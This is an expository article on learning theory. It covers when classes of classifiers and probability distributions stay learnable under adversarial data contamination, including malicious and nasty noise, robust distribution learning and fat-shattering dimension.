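# Classes that can be learned from clean data but not from contaminated data

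## What it means to learn a class, and to learn it from contaminated data

Learning theory is the part of computer science and statistics that studies when a procedure, called a learner, can recover the source of its data from a finite sample, and how large that sample has to be. The learner needs prior knowledge in the form of a class, which is a set of candidate sources fixed before any data arrive. The class might hold all bell curves, or all rules of the form "yes if the reading is at least t". A class is learnable if one learner can reach any desired accuracy from a finite sample, whichever member of the class produced the data.

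Real data rarely fit an assumed class exactly. Records go missing, entries from other sources get mixed in, and sometimes a person tampers with the data. The question is then whether a learnable class stays learnable when a small share of the data is corrupt. Classes of yes/no classifiers do, though with some loss of accuracy. But some classes of probability distributions that can be learned to any accuracy from clean data become unlearnable once an adversary may remove a tiny share of the probability mass.

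### Learning from clean data

The standard definition of learning a class of yes/no functions is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, which goes back to Leslie Valiant's work of 1984. Let H be the class, c an unknown function in H, and D an unknown distribution over inputs. The learner receives m labelled examples (x, c(x)), with each x drawn independently from D, and outputs a function h. Its error is the probability that h(x) differs from c(x) on a fresh input from D. In the textbook version given in *Foundations for Machine Learning* (Stefanus, 2018), H is PAC learnable if there are a learner and a function m(ε, δ) such that, for every accuracy ε, every failure probability δ, every D and every c in H, a sample of at least m(ε, δ) examples gives error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The smallest such m is the sample complexity. It depends on ε and δ but not on c or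 D, so one knows in advance how much data is enough.

A threshold rule on the real line answers yes when x ≥ t. One learner for this class puts its threshold at the smallest input labeled yes, or always answers no if the sample has no yes. It errs only on inputs between the true t and that smallest yes. If at least one example lands in the interval just above t that has probability ε, the error is at most ε. All m examples miss that interval with probability (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm), so ln(1/δ)/ε examples are enough. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is 30 examples.

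The usual measure of a class's complexity is its VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds have VC dimension 1, so they are about as simple as a class can be by this measure. A threshold can give a single point either label, but no threshold gives yes to the smaller of two points and no to the larger. A class of yes/no functions is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

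Distribution learning drops the labels. An unknown distribution p from a known class Q generates independent draws, and the learner has to output a distribution close to p. Closeness means total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

TV(p, q) = sup over events A of |p(A) − q(A)| = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

Let p give the outcomes a, b and c the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and let q give them 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The differences are 0.1, 0.1 and −0.2. Their absolute values sum to 0.4, and the total variation distance is half of that, 0.2. The event "a or b" attains this distance, since its probability is 0.8 under p and 0.6 under q. The distance is also the smallest possible probability that a draw from p and a draw from q differ when the two are generated jointly, so here they can be made to differ only 20% of the time.

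Bousquet, Kane and Moran (2019), in *The Optimal Approximation Factor in Density Estimation*, explain why total variation suits a setting with no assumptions about the source. It is bounded, and it stays meaningful when one distribution gives probability zero to an outcome that the other can produce. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common alternative, can be infinite in that case. An adversary can create this situation by deleting a rare outcome, which changes the distribution only slightly in total variation.

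The definition of learnability mirrors the PAC one. *Actually, All Learnable Distribution Classes Are Privately Learnable* (Afzali, Ashtiani and colleagues, 2026) defines Q as learnable if there are a learner A and a function n(ε, δ) such that, for every p in Q and every ε and δ, a sample S of at least n(ε, δ) draws from p gives TV(A(S), p) ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

The number of distributions in a class is a poor guide to how hard the class is to learn. There are uncountably many point masses on the real line, each of which always produces the same number. They are all at distance 1 from each other, yet a single draw identifies the right one. Learning the class of all distributions over k given outcomes takes on the order of k/ε² draws. The class of all distributions over the whole numbers is not learnable, because no finite sample determines how probability is spread over the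 unseen outcomes.

Learnability requires success for every ε, so to prove a class unlearnable, it is enough to find one accuracy that no learner reaches. A class that can be learned to one fixed accuracy, but not necessarily further, is called weakly learnable. For yes/no functions, weak learnability implies learnability, but for distributions it does not.

### When the source lies outside the class

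All of this assumed data from an exact member of the class, which is the realizable case. In the agnostic case the data may come from anything, and the standard for the learner is the best member of the class. For yes/no functions the source becomes an arbitrary distribution over pairs of input and label, and the learner's error may exceed that of the best function in H by at most ε. For distributions, write opt for the smallest distance between the source p and a member of Q. Ben-David, Bie and colleagues (2024), in *Distribution Learnability and Robustness*, call Q α-robustly learnable if some learner achieves

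TV(A(S), p) ≤ α · opt + ε

with probability at least 1 − δ, for every source p whatsoever, from a sample whose size depends only on ε and δ. The class is robustly learnable if some constant α works. (Some writers keep the word "agnostic" for α = 1 and call everything else semi-agnostic.)

The same condition also describes contamination. Suppose an adversary turns a member q of the class into p by moving at most a share η of the probability mass, so that TV(p, q) ≤ η. We want a learner that has error at most αη + ε without knowing η. A learner with the agnostic guarantee achieves this, because opt is at most η. Conversely, any source p lies at some distance opt from the class, so we can treat it as a member that an adversary corrupted at level opt (or slightly more, if no member attains the minimum). A learner that handles every contamination level therefore meets the agnostic bound. The two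 descriptions are equivalent because a corrupted distribution is still a distribution. Classification is more complicated because an adversary may tamper with labels alone or with inputs too, and Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, treats these as separate noise models.

The definition allows an error of αη because some such error is unavoidable when the aim is to recover the clean member. Suppose q₁ and q₂ are two members at distance 2η. Their average, (q₁ + q₂)/2, is within η of both, so the adversary can turn either one into it. The data then have the same distribution in both cases, and the learner's output is at least η away from q₁ or q₂. If the aim is to match the corrupted source, some error is allowed because the foreign part may be any distribution, and no learner can learn arbitrary distributions.

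The constant α must be allowed to exceed 1, because otherwise even classes with only two members would not be learnable. Bousquet and colleagues proved that 2 is the best factor achievable in general for finite classes, and that this rises to 3 if the learner must output one of the candidates. When there are too many possible outcomes, a sample of bounded size is not enough to estimate the distance between an unknown source and a candidate. The learner can then only compare candidates with each other on selected events, which loses a constant factor. On a small fixed set of k outcomes, α = 1 is possible with roughly k/ε² draws.

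A class with α = 50 would still count as robustly learnable, though such a large constant would be poor engineering. But α must stay fixed as η shrinks. If α could equal 1/η, the error bound would be 1, which any output satisfies because total variation never exceeds 1. A fixed α keeps the bound proportional to the contamination. With α = 3, a contamination level of 1% adds at most three percentage points of error, and a level of 0.01% adds at most 0.03 points. Suppose every learner for some class has a worst-case error of √η. At η = 0.01 the error is 0.1, which is ten times η, and at η = 0.0001 it is 0.01, which is a hundred times η. The ratio keeps growing as η shrinks, so no constant α works and the class is not robustly learnable, even though its error goes to zero with η.

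### Adding data and removing data

An adversary who may move any η of the mass can both put data in and take data out. It pays to separate the two. Under additive contamination the source becomes a mixture of the clean member p and an arbitrary distribution r:

p′ = (1 − η)p + ηr

This is the statistician Peter Huber's model with a slightly different target. Ben-David and colleagues ask the learner to approximate p′, while in Huber's model it must approximate p. The two are within η of each other, so by the triangle inequality a learner for one target also works for the other, with α + 1 in place of α.

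Under subtractive contamination the roles are reversed, and the clean member is the mixture:

p = (1 − η)p′ + ηr, which gives p′ = (p − ηr)/(1 − η)

The adversary removes the portion ηr from p and rescales the remainder so that it sums to 1. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) describes this as selective censoring, in which each draw from p is removed from the data with a probability that depends on its value. For example, survey data are censored this way when the unhappiest customers never return the survey.

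Take a clean distribution with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on outcomes a, b and c, and let η = 0.1.

| Source | a | b | c | Distance from clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0 |
| Add 10%, all on c | 0.540 | 0.270 | 0.190 | 0.090 |
| Add 10%, all on a | 0.640 | 0.270 | 0.090 | 0.040 |
| Remove 10%, all from c | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.100 |
| Remove 10%, all from a | 0.556 | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.044 |

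Addition can dilute c to 0.09 but no lower, because p′(x) is always at least (1 − η)p(x). Removal can remove c entirely, but if c had probability 0.11, 0.01 would remain before rescaling. Addition can also create an outcome d that the clean source never produces, which removal cannot do. If only a rare outcome distinguishes one member of a class from another, the type of contamination determines whether the learner still has any evidence to tell them apart.

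Any change within total variation η can be made by one removal followed by one addition. The distributions (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) from the earlier example share a common part (0.4, 0.2, 0.2) of mass 0.8. To turn the first into the second, we remove the 0.2 outside the common part, rescale, and mix in 20% of pure c. Removal alone and addition alone are special cases of general contamination, so a class that withstands general contamination withstands each of them. A class that withstands either one is learnable from clean data, since mixing p with itself is allowed at every contamination level and leaves p unchanged.

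Vallinayagam and colleagues proved that telling two known distributions apart takes the same number of samples, up to constant factors, under additive, subtractive and total variation contamination, once the contamination level is rescaled by a factor of about 2 at most. Any large difference between additive and subtractive contamination therefore has to come from the richness of the class being learned.

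### Adversaries who act before or after the draw

*On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (Lechner, Bie and Kamath, 2025) calls an adversary oblivious if it changes the distribution before the sample is drawn, as in the formulas above. The sample then consists of independent draws from the changed distribution. An oblivious adversary may know p and the learner's algorithm, but it can't see the sample before it acts. An adaptive adversary sees the m clean draws and then adds or deletes up to ηm points of its choice. The learner should come within αη + ε of the clean source p. Oblivious and adaptive adversaries can each either add or delete, which gives four kinds of adversary.

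| | Adds data | Removes data |
|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | m independent draws from (1 − η)p + ηr | m independent draws from p′, where p = (1 − η)p′ + ηr |
| Adaptive | m draws from p, then up to ηm points inserted after inspection | m draws from p, then up to ηm points deleted after inspection |

Inspecting the sample helps an adversary because repeated outcomes carry information about the distribution. Let p be uniform over 10,000 outcomes and draw 1,000 times. About 48 of the draws will repeat an earlier outcome, and a learner can estimate the number of possible outcomes from that count. With η = 0.1, the adaptive adversary may delete 100 points, so it can delete all the repeats and leave what looks like a sample from a set of billions. An oblivious adversary that removes probability mass can only reduce the number of possible outcomes or make their probabilities uneven, and either change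 produces more repeats.

An adaptive adversary can also imitate an oblivious one, up to a small change in η to allow for the random number of foreign points, so impossibility results for oblivious adversaries carry over to adaptive ones. Vallinayagam and colleagues found that the two adversaries are about equally strong when the task is to tell two fixed distributions apart.

All four adversaries corrupt the training data. Much of the literature on "adversarial robustness" instead assumes clean training data and an adversary who perturbs the inputs when the classifier is in use. For that problem, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) proved in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* that robustness requires no more samples than ordinary PAC learning of yes/no functions, up to constant factors.

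### What a separation result has to prove

Separating clean from contaminated learning requires a single class Q and two proofs about it. The first shows that some learner, given a finite number n(ε, δ) of clean samples, succeeds on every member of Q. The second shows that for every constant α there are a contamination level η and a margin ε such that no learner, at any sample size, guarantees error at most αη + ε on all corrupted versions of members of Q.

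Ben-David and colleagues proved that, for every function g that grows faster than linearly, some class can be learned from at most log(1/δ) · g(1/ε) clean draws but is not robustly learnable for any α, even when the adversary is oblivious and may only remove mass.

Proving that a class cannot be learned from contaminated data takes a whole family of corrupted sources that are far apart in total variation but whose samples look alike at any fixed sample size. A single source is not enough, because a learner that ignores its data and always outputs that source would be perfect on it. The proof must also show that no finite sample suffices, not only that contamination increases the number of samples needed. Vallinayagam and colleagues give pairs of distributions for which a slight rise in the contamination level multiplies the necessary sample size by a polynomial factor, but those problems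 remain solvable. Q must also be infinite, since Bousquet and colleagues showed that every finite class is robustly learnable with α = 2.

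## 1984 to 2026: in yes/no classification, contamination costs accuracy but not learnability

In 1985, a year after introducing PAC learning, Valiant asked what happens when some of the examples are corrupt. He suggested that "the learning phenomenon is only feasible with very low error rates", as Kearns and Li recount in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*.

An adversary who controls a share η of the examples can keep the learner's error at about η or above, however much data the learner gets. But if a class of yes/no functions is learnable from clean data, some learner still reaches error 2η + ε for every η and every ε > 0, so the class is robustly learnable with factor α = 2.

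### Finite VC dimension and uniform convergence

For a class H of yes/no functions, four properties always occur together:

- H is learnable in the realizable case.
- H is learnable in the agnostic case.
- H has finite VC dimension.
- H has the uniform convergence property: one large enough sample estimates the error of every function in H at the same time, to any chosen precision, and the necessary sample size does not depend on the source.

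*Realizable Learning is All You Need* (Hopkins, Kane and colleagues, 2024) credits the equivalence of realizable and agnostic learnability to Vapnik and Chervonenkis, to Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth, and to Haussler. The paper calls it one of the best known results in learning theory, and among the most surprising because the agnostic learner can assume so much less about the data.

Learnable yes/no classes remain learnable under contamination mainly because of uniform convergence, which means that a large enough sample very likely gives accurate error estimates for every function in H at once. For one function fixed in advance, the error rate on a sample is close to the true error rate for the same reason that a poll is close to an election result. But a learner picks its function after looking at the sample, and may pick one that did well by luck. This can't happen if all the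 estimates are accurate, so the learner can choose the function with the fewest mistakes on the sample, a method known as empirical risk minimization. Suppose every estimate is accurate to within 0.01 and the best function in H has error 0.05. That function errs on at most 6% of the sample, so the chosen function also errs on at most 6%, and its true error is at most 0.07. Uniform convergence therefore implies agnostic learnability, which implies realizable learnability, the special case where the best function has error zero.

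A class that is learnable from clean data must have finite VC dimension. Suppose the VC dimension is infinite and a learner uses m examples. Then H can label some set of 2m points in every possible way. Let the inputs be uniform over those points, and let a fair coin fix each point's label. The learner sees at most m of the points and can only guess on the rest, which are at least half of the total, so its expected error is at least ¼. Some function in H therefore causes an expected error of at least ¼. Since no error exceeds 1, the error is then above ⅛ with probability at least 1/7. This holds for every m, so no finite sample size guarantees error at most ⅛ with a failure probability below 1/7.

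Finite VC dimension implies uniform convergence. A class of VC dimension d can label m points in at most (em/d)^d ways once m ≥ d. With d = 10 and m = 1,000 that is about 2 × 10²⁴, out of about 10³⁰¹ possible labellings. If some function's error rate on a sample of m points is far from its true error rate, its error rate on a second, independent sample of m points will probably be quite different. For any one labelling of the 2m points, the probability that a random split into halves produces a large difference shrinks exponentially in m. The number of labellings the class can produce grows only polynomially in m, so for large m the chance that any of them produces a large difference is negligible.

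The agnostic guarantee covers an adversary who corrupts only labels. If the adversary changes the labels on inputs of total probability η, the clean function disagrees with the corrupted labels at rate η, so the best function in H disagrees with them at rate at most η. The learner's output disagrees with the corrupted labels at rate at most η + ε, and therefore with the clean function at rate at most 2η + ε. The case where the adversary may also choose the inputs needs a separate argument.

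### Malicious noise and the bound of Kearns and Li

Valiant's corrupt examples follow the model now known as malicious noise. Independently for each example, with probability η, an adversary supplies any input with any label. Otherwise, the learner receives an honest example (x, c(x)), with x drawn from the input distribution D. The adversary may know c, D, the learner's algorithm and everything the learner has received so far, but it does not choose which examples it replaces. The honest examples are therefore still a fair sample from D, with foreign data added, much as in additive contamination.

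The method of fewest mistakes still works against this adversary. In a large sample of m examples, about ηm come from the adversary. The true function c can be wrong only on those, so the chosen function h makes at most about ηm mistakes. In the worst case, all of h's mistakes fall on the (1 − η)m clean examples, giving an error rate of η/(1 − η) on them. By uniform convergence, the true error of h is at most η/(1 − η) + ε. With η = 0.1, that is 0.111 + ε.

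Kearns and Li proved that no learner does better, as long as it outputs a fixed yes/no rule. In their proof, the adversary makes two functions impossible to tell apart, and the learner has separate supplies of yes examples and no examples. Diochnos gives a shorter proof with a single supply, which needs only that the class contains two functions c₁ and c₂ that agree on some input u and disagree on some input v. Suppose both answer yes at u, while c₁ answers yes and c₂ answers no at v.

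The input distribution gives v probability ε and u the rest. Whenever the adversary gets a turn, it supplies v with the wrong label. The learner then receives

- (u, yes) with probability (1 − η)(1 − ε),
- v with the right label with probability (1 − η)ε,
- v with the wrong label with probability η.

The last two are equal when (1 − η)ε = η, so ε = η/(1 − η). For η = 0.1, ε is 1/9, and the data look as follows.

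| Example | If c₁ is the true function | If c₂ is the true function |
|---|---|---|
| (u, yes) | 0.9 × 8/9 = 0.8 | 0.9 × 8/9 = 0.8 |
| (v, yes) | 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.1, honest | 0.1, from the adversary |
| (v, no) | 0.1, from the adversary | 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.1, honest |

The two columns contain the same numbers, so the learner's output has the same distribution in both cases, whatever the sample size. A rule that answers yes at v has error 1/9 if c₂ is the true function, and a rule that answers no has error 1/9 if c₁ is. So for one of the two functions, the learner has error of at least 1/9 with probability at least ½. An adversary with a higher contamination rate than it needs can use the excess to supply honest examples.

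Kearns and Li state the result as a limit on noise, showing that no learner can guarantee error below ε once the malicious noise rate reaches ε/(1 + ε). Guaranteeing 90% accuracy therefore requires a noise rate below 0.1/1.1, or about 9.1%. Kearns and Li saw this as partial confirmation of Valiant's pessimism, but added that learning can compensate for any kind of error in the data if something keeps those errors rare.

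The floor exists because the adversary chooses the corruption. If each label instead flips at random with probability η < ½, more data drives the error to zero. Diochnos explains that a function with true error R disagrees with a share η + (1 − 2η)R of the noisy labels. At η = 0.1, the true function disagrees with 10% of them and a function with error 0.05 disagrees with 14%. The noise narrows the gaps between functions but leaves their ranking unchanged, so the function with the fewest mistakes is still the right choice. Learning does require a larger sample, by a factor of 1/(1 − 2η)² in the bound that Diochnos proves for finite classes, which is about 1.6 at η = 0.1 and 25 at η = 0.4.

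Malicious noise also increases the number of examples needed, especially when the target error ε is close to the floor. Suppose the noise rate is ε/(1 + ε) − Δ, which is Δ below the rate that makes error ε unattainable. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* proves that a learner for a class of VC dimension d then needs at least on the order of ε/Δ² + d/Δ examples. With ε = 0.1 and d = 10, ignoring constant factors, this is 2,000 examples at Δ = 0.01 and 110,000 at Δ = 0.001.

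### Nasty noise

In 2002 Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz introduced nasty noise, a model with a stronger adversary. The adversary sees the whole clean sample and then chooses about ηm examples to replace. It can therefore remove the most informative honest examples, which a malicious adversary cannot do. In the terms used for distributions, it is an adaptive adversary that both deletes and adds examples.

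Choosing the function with the fewest mistakes still works, with error 2η + ε. Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit*, explain the factor of 2. The true function makes at most ηm mistakes on the corrupted sample, so the chosen function h makes at most ηm too. All of these may fall on examples that the adversary left alone, and h may also be wrong on all ηm examples that the adversary removed. So h errs on at most 2ηm of the original m examples. The learner never sees the original sample, but uniform convergence still applies to it, so any function in H that errs on at most a share 2η of it has true error not much above 2η.

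Deletion does no more damage than this because each deleted example adds at most one mistake, and the adversary can delete only ηm examples. Finite VC dimension is therefore enough for learning under nasty noise. It is also necessary, since nasty noise at rate zero is clean data. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, call the equivalence well known and straightforward, so they study efficient algorithms instead, for which the two kinds of noise can differ.

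The factor 2 is optimal for fixed yes/no rules. Take two functions that differ only at one input, and let that input have probability 2η. The adversary flips half of that input's labels. With η = 0.1, the learner sees the input in 20% of the data, half labeled yes and half labeled no, and whichever answer it chooses may be wrong on all 20%. A malicious adversary can't do this to an input of probability 0.2, because on average it can replace only a tenth of that input's clean examples. That leaves 18% of the data with the right label and at most 10% with the wrong one.

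### Rules that flip coins

In both constructions, a learner could answer at random on the disputed input v. If it answers yes half the time, it errs with probability 1/18 instead of 1/9 in the malicious case, whichever function is true. Kearns and Li remarked that their results also hold for randomized hypotheses, but their bound on malicious noise loses a factor of two for these.

How much randomized rules can gain in general remained open for more than two decades. In 1999 Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved that no learner can get its error below ½ · η/(1 − η) under malicious noise, but the lowest error they could reach with a sample of reasonable size was 6/7 of η/(1 − η). *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, April 2026) gave the best possible constants for malicious noise, nasty noise and label noise.

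| Adversary | Best fixed rule | Best randomized rule | The two at η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | η/(1 − η) | ½ · η/(1 − η) | 0.111 and 0.056 |
| Nasty, input distribution unknown | 2η | 1.5η | 0.20 and 0.15 |
| Nasty, input distribution known | 2η | η | 0.20 and 0.10 |
| Changes labels only | 2η | η | 0.20 and 0.10 |

Every error in the table is measured against the clean function, and a learner can achieve each one to within an extra ε. For malicious noise, a sample on the order of d/ε² is enough.

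Blanc's learner for malicious noise considers every function in H that might be the true one, called a candidate. If a candidate is true, the adversary must have supplied every example that contradicts it. The learner looks for one randomized rule that is accurate enough on the remaining examples for all candidates at once. These requirements conflict, but a candidate that contradicts many examples implies a lot of noise, so its accuracy requirement is looser. By the minimax theorem of game theory, such a rule exists if, for every weighting of the candidates, some rule does well on the weighted average. For given weights, Blanc's rule takes the majority vote of seven functions drawn at random according to the weights with probability 16/19, and otherwise uses a single function drawn the same way. If functions with 60% of the weight output yes on an input, the rule outputs yes there about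 69% of the time.

The majority vote matters because, as Blanc proved, a learner restricted to random mixtures of functions from H can't reach the optimal errors, even for some classes of VC dimension 1. A learner that outputs a fixed rule loses nothing by staying within H, because the function in H with the fewest mistakes is optimal for such learners. Blanc also notes that coin flips help only when single inputs recur often in the data. If no input has substantial probability, a learner can flip the coin once for each input and keep the answer, which gives a fixed rule with about the same error.

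The figure of 1.5η for nasty noise combines the effects of adding and removing data. Let η = 0.1, and suppose the clean distribution gives probability 0.1 to an input r, 0.1 to an input w, and the remaining 0.8 to thousands of ordinary inputs. The labels may be anything. The adversary replaces nearly all copies of w with mislabeled copies of r. It leaves just enough copies of w for w to look like an ordinary input, and mislabels those too.

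The learner now sees r labelled yes and no equally often, and flipping a coin there adds 0.05 to its error. It may know that one of the thousands of other labels is wrong, but it can't tell which, so it does best to accept them all. That adds another 0.1 at w, for a total of 0.15. A learner that knows the input distribution can detect that w should make up a tenth of the data but hardly appears, which is why knowing the distribution brings the error down to η. A separate supply of clean unlabelled inputs works too. Klivans and colleagues have since reached η + ε with an algorithm that is efficient if it has a subroutine for finding the function with the fewest mistakes.

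### The reduction of 2022

Some classes are learnable without uniform convergence, so the proof through uniform convergence does not cover them. Hopkins and colleagues repeat an example by Benedek and Itai, in which the input is a uniformly random number between 0 and 1 and the learner knows this. The class contains every function that outputs yes on a finite set of numbers and no elsewhere, plus the function that always outputs yes. The learner needs only one clean example. If the label is yes, it outputs "always yes", and otherwise "always no". With probability 1, its output has zero error. Uniform convergence fails because, when the true function is "always yes", the function that outputs yes only on the inputs in the sample makes no mistakes on the sample but has a true error of 1, however large the sample is.

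In 2022 Hopkins, Kane, Lovett and Mahajan found a way to turn any clean-data learner into an agnostic one without uniform convergence. Their preprint (Hopkins, Kane and colleagues, 2023) contains the full proof. Let A be a learner that needs n(ε, δ) clean examples. The agnostic learner built from A works in three steps.

1. It draws n = n(ε/2, δ/2) inputs and ignores their labels.
2. For every way in which some function in H labels these inputs, it runs A on the inputs with those labels. It collects the outputs in a list.
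3. It draws fresh labelled examples from the real source and returns the rule on the list that makes the fewest mistakes on them.

To see why this works, let h* be the best function in H for the real source, and let opt be its error. One of the labellings that step 2 tries is the one h* gives the n inputs. In that run, A receives a clean sample from h*, even if many of the real labels are wrong. So with probability at least 1 − δ/2, A returns a rule h′ that differs from h* on inputs of total probability at most ε/2. The error of h′ on the real source is therefore at most opt + ε/2.

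The learner can't identify which run produced h′, but the list has at most 2ⁿ rules. So step 3 needs on the order of (n + log(1/δ))/ε² labelled examples to estimate every rule's error to within ε/4 with probability at least 1 − δ/2. The estimate for h′ is then at most opt + ¾ε. The selected rule's estimate is no higher, so its true error is at most opt + ε. The two failure probabilities add up to δ.

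With ε = δ = 0.1 for thresholds on the real line, the learner from the first section needs ln(20)/0.05, or 60 clean examples, for accuracy 0.05 and failure probability 0.05. Thresholds can label 60 distinct points in only 61 of about 10¹⁸ possible ways, so step 2 produces 61 rules. By Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far sample averages are likely to be from true averages, about 6,240 labelled examples are enough for step 3. In the example by Benedek and Itai, one unlabelled input is enough, and step 2 returns only two rules, "always yes" and "always no". If the real source's labels are random and 70% yes, step 3 picks "always yes", which has error 0.3, the lowest in the class.

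The list only has to contain a good substitute for h*, not for every function in H at once. The learner builds the list without using the labels in step 3. Hopkins and colleagues call such a list a non-uniform cover. This weaker requirement makes uniform convergence unnecessary.

The reduction applies whenever the input distribution comes from a known family, whatever that family is. No finite combinatorial quantity like the VC dimension determines learnability in this setting, so theorists had no characterization through which to prove the equivalence. With modifications, the reduction also covers:

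- classification with more than two labels, and many kinds of numerical prediction, if a coarsened version of the class is learnable;
- prediction when an adversary perturbs the inputs at test time;
- functions that are undefined on part of the input space;
- learners that must satisfy certain fairness or stability conditions, or that may only ask for averages over the data.

It also covers malicious noise, where the adversary may supply some of the inputs drawn in step 1. The learner then repeats step 2 on every subset of a suitable size. If the adversary supplied 2 of 20 inputs, there are 190 subsets of size 18, and one of them contains none of the adversary's inputs. This learner tolerates any noise rate below ε/(1 + ε), the limit of Kearns and Li.

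In this reduction, the learner may run A an enormous number of times, so the result concerns the amount of data, not the computing time. The number of possible labellings must be finite, or the learner must be able to make it finite by rounding. If a label can be any real number, one exact label can reveal the whole function, and the slightest noise destroys that information. In the agnostic version, the corruption may affect only the labels, and the inputs must still follow a distribution from the family.

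The subset trick can't recover inputs that an adversary has deleted. This doesn't matter for classes of finite VC dimension, as the argument for nasty noise shows, but it can matter when the VC dimension is infinite. Hopkins and colleagues describe a class, together with a restricted family of input distributions, that is learnable from clean data but not after an adversary deletes a small share of the sample. Each distribution in the family has its own rare input, which identifies the distribution, and the adversary deletes every copy of that input.

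### What theorists expected in 2022

Hopkins and colleagues regarded such cases as limits of an otherwise general rule. They wrote that almost every reasonable variant of learning has some equivalence between the realizable and agnostic cases, including regression, classification with many labels, online learning and private learning. They also proposed the guiding principle that if a learner can have a desirable property, such as tolerance to noise, for all finite classes, it can have a version of that property for all learnable ones. They stressed that this is a guide and not a theorem, since many applications require some change to the property.

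Researchers therefore expected contamination to change the error a learner can reach and the number of examples it needs, but not which classes are learnable. The question was still open for classes of probability distributions. Ben-David and colleagues observed that earlier work on robust distribution learning had mostly covered particular classes, such as bell curves, and so did little to show whether learnability implies robust learnability in general.

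## 1990s to 2025: real-valued functions that can be learned only from exact labels

A label that can be any number between 0 and 1 can carry far more information than a yes or a no. This makes it possible to build a class that can be learned from one example if the label is exact, but cannot be learned from any amount of data if the labels are slightly off. *Optimal Learners for Realizable Regression* (Attias, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) traces this construction to section 6 of *Fat-Shattering and the Learnability of Real-Valued Functions* (Bartlett, Long and Williamson, 1994).

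Regression is the prediction of numbers. Its realizable setting is the same as for yes/no functions, except that the error of the learner's output h is the average of |h(x) − f(x)| over fresh inputs, where f is the true function.

### A function's identity in its fine digits

List the nonempty finite sets of whole numbers as A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on, and let

f_i(x) = ¾ · 1[x ∈ A_i] + 2^−(i+2)

where 1[x ∈ A_i] is 1 if x belongs to A_i and 0 otherwise. The large term depends on x. The small term is the same for every x and depends only on i.

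Any list will do, but a convenient one takes A_i to be the set of positions of the 1s in the binary form of i, counting from 0 at the right. The number 13 is 1101 in binary, so A₁₃ = {0, 2, 3}. Then f₁₃(2) = 0.75 + 2^−15 = 0.750030517578125, and f₁₃(1) = 2^−15 = 0.000030517578125.

Suppose the learner receives the label 0.750030517578125. Because the label is above 0.75, the learner subtracts 0.75, gets 2^−15, and determines that i = 13. It can then compute f₁₃ on every input. A single example gives zero error for every function in the class and every input distribution.

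Rounding every label to the nearer of 0 and ¾ leaves the class of functions that equal ¾ on a finite set and 0 elsewhere. This class can label any finite set of points in every possible way, so the argument about infinite VC dimension applies. Suppose the learner uses m examples, with inputs uniform over the 2m numbers from 6 to 2m + 5. Suppose also that the true set contains 5, and that a fair coin decides whether each of the 2m inputs belongs to it too. At least half of these inputs are missing from the sample, and on those any prediction is off by at least ⅜ on average. The expected error is therefore at least 3/16, however large m is.

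Including 5 in the set keeps the hidden term small. Every set that contains 5 has an index i of at least 32, so rounding moves each label by at most 2^−34, about 6 × 10⁻¹¹. Some member of the class fits the rounded labels to within that distance, while the learner is off by 0.1875. An error bound of the form α · opt + 0.1 would therefore need α above a billion. Replacing 5 with 6 shrinks the hidden term to at most 2^−66, and using larger and larger numbers rules out every constant α. The class is learnable in the realizable case but not in the agnostic case.

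Rounding in ordinary computer arithmetic can erase the hidden term. A standard 64-bit floating-point number between ½ and 1 has binary digits only up to the 53rd place, so a label just above ¾ loses that term when i exceeds 51. Labels stored this way can encode every subset of {0, 1, 2, 3, 4} but not every subset of {0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5}. The set {40} would need a label with more than a trillion binary digits.

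### Fat-shattering dimension

For real-valued functions, Kearns and Schapire introduced a version of the VC dimension with a margin γ. A class γ-fat-shatters the points x₁, …, x_n if there are reference levels s₁, …, s_n such that, for every choice of "above" or "below" at each point, some function in the class has

- h(x_j) ≥ s_j + γ at every point marked "above", and
- h(x_j) ≤ s_j − γ at every point marked "below".

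The γ-fat-shattering dimension is the size of the largest set of points that the class γ-fat-shatters. For functions that take only the values 0 and 1, it equals the VC dimension for every γ up to ½.

The class of all nondecreasing functions from the real line to [0, 1] has a finite γ-fat-shattering dimension at every scale γ, but the dimension grows as γ shrinks. Suppose the class γ-fat-shatters n points x_1 < ... < x_n with levels s_1, ..., s_n. Some function in the class must be at least γ above s_j at x_j and at least γ below s_{j+1} at x_{j+1}. Since the function can't decrease, s_{j+1} is at least s_j + 2γ. All the levels must lie between γ and 1 − γ, so n is at most 1/(2γ). The levels γ, 3γ, 5γ and so on reach this bound, so the dimension is 5 at γ = 0.1 and 50 at γ = 0.01.

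By contrast, for any γ below ⅜, the functions f_i γ-fat-shatter every finite set of large enough numbers, so their γ-fat-shattering dimension is infinite. The reference levels for this can all be set near ⅜.

Bartlett and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions on the noise, which is random and independent from one example to the next, a class is learnable from noisy labels if and only if its fat-shattering dimension is finite at every scale. Under slightly different conditions, which bell-curve noise satisfies, a polynomial number of examples is enough exactly when the dimension grows polynomially as the scale γ shrinks. So random noise can make a class unlearnable even without an adversary. Random flips of yes/no labels only increase the number of examples the learner needs, but in the class of the f_i, random noise hides which function is true. If noise with standard deviation 0.001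 is added to the labels of the example above, the average of a million labels is still uncertain by about 10⁻⁶, some 17,000 times the hidden term. For any larger sample, the class contains functions with a smaller hidden term.

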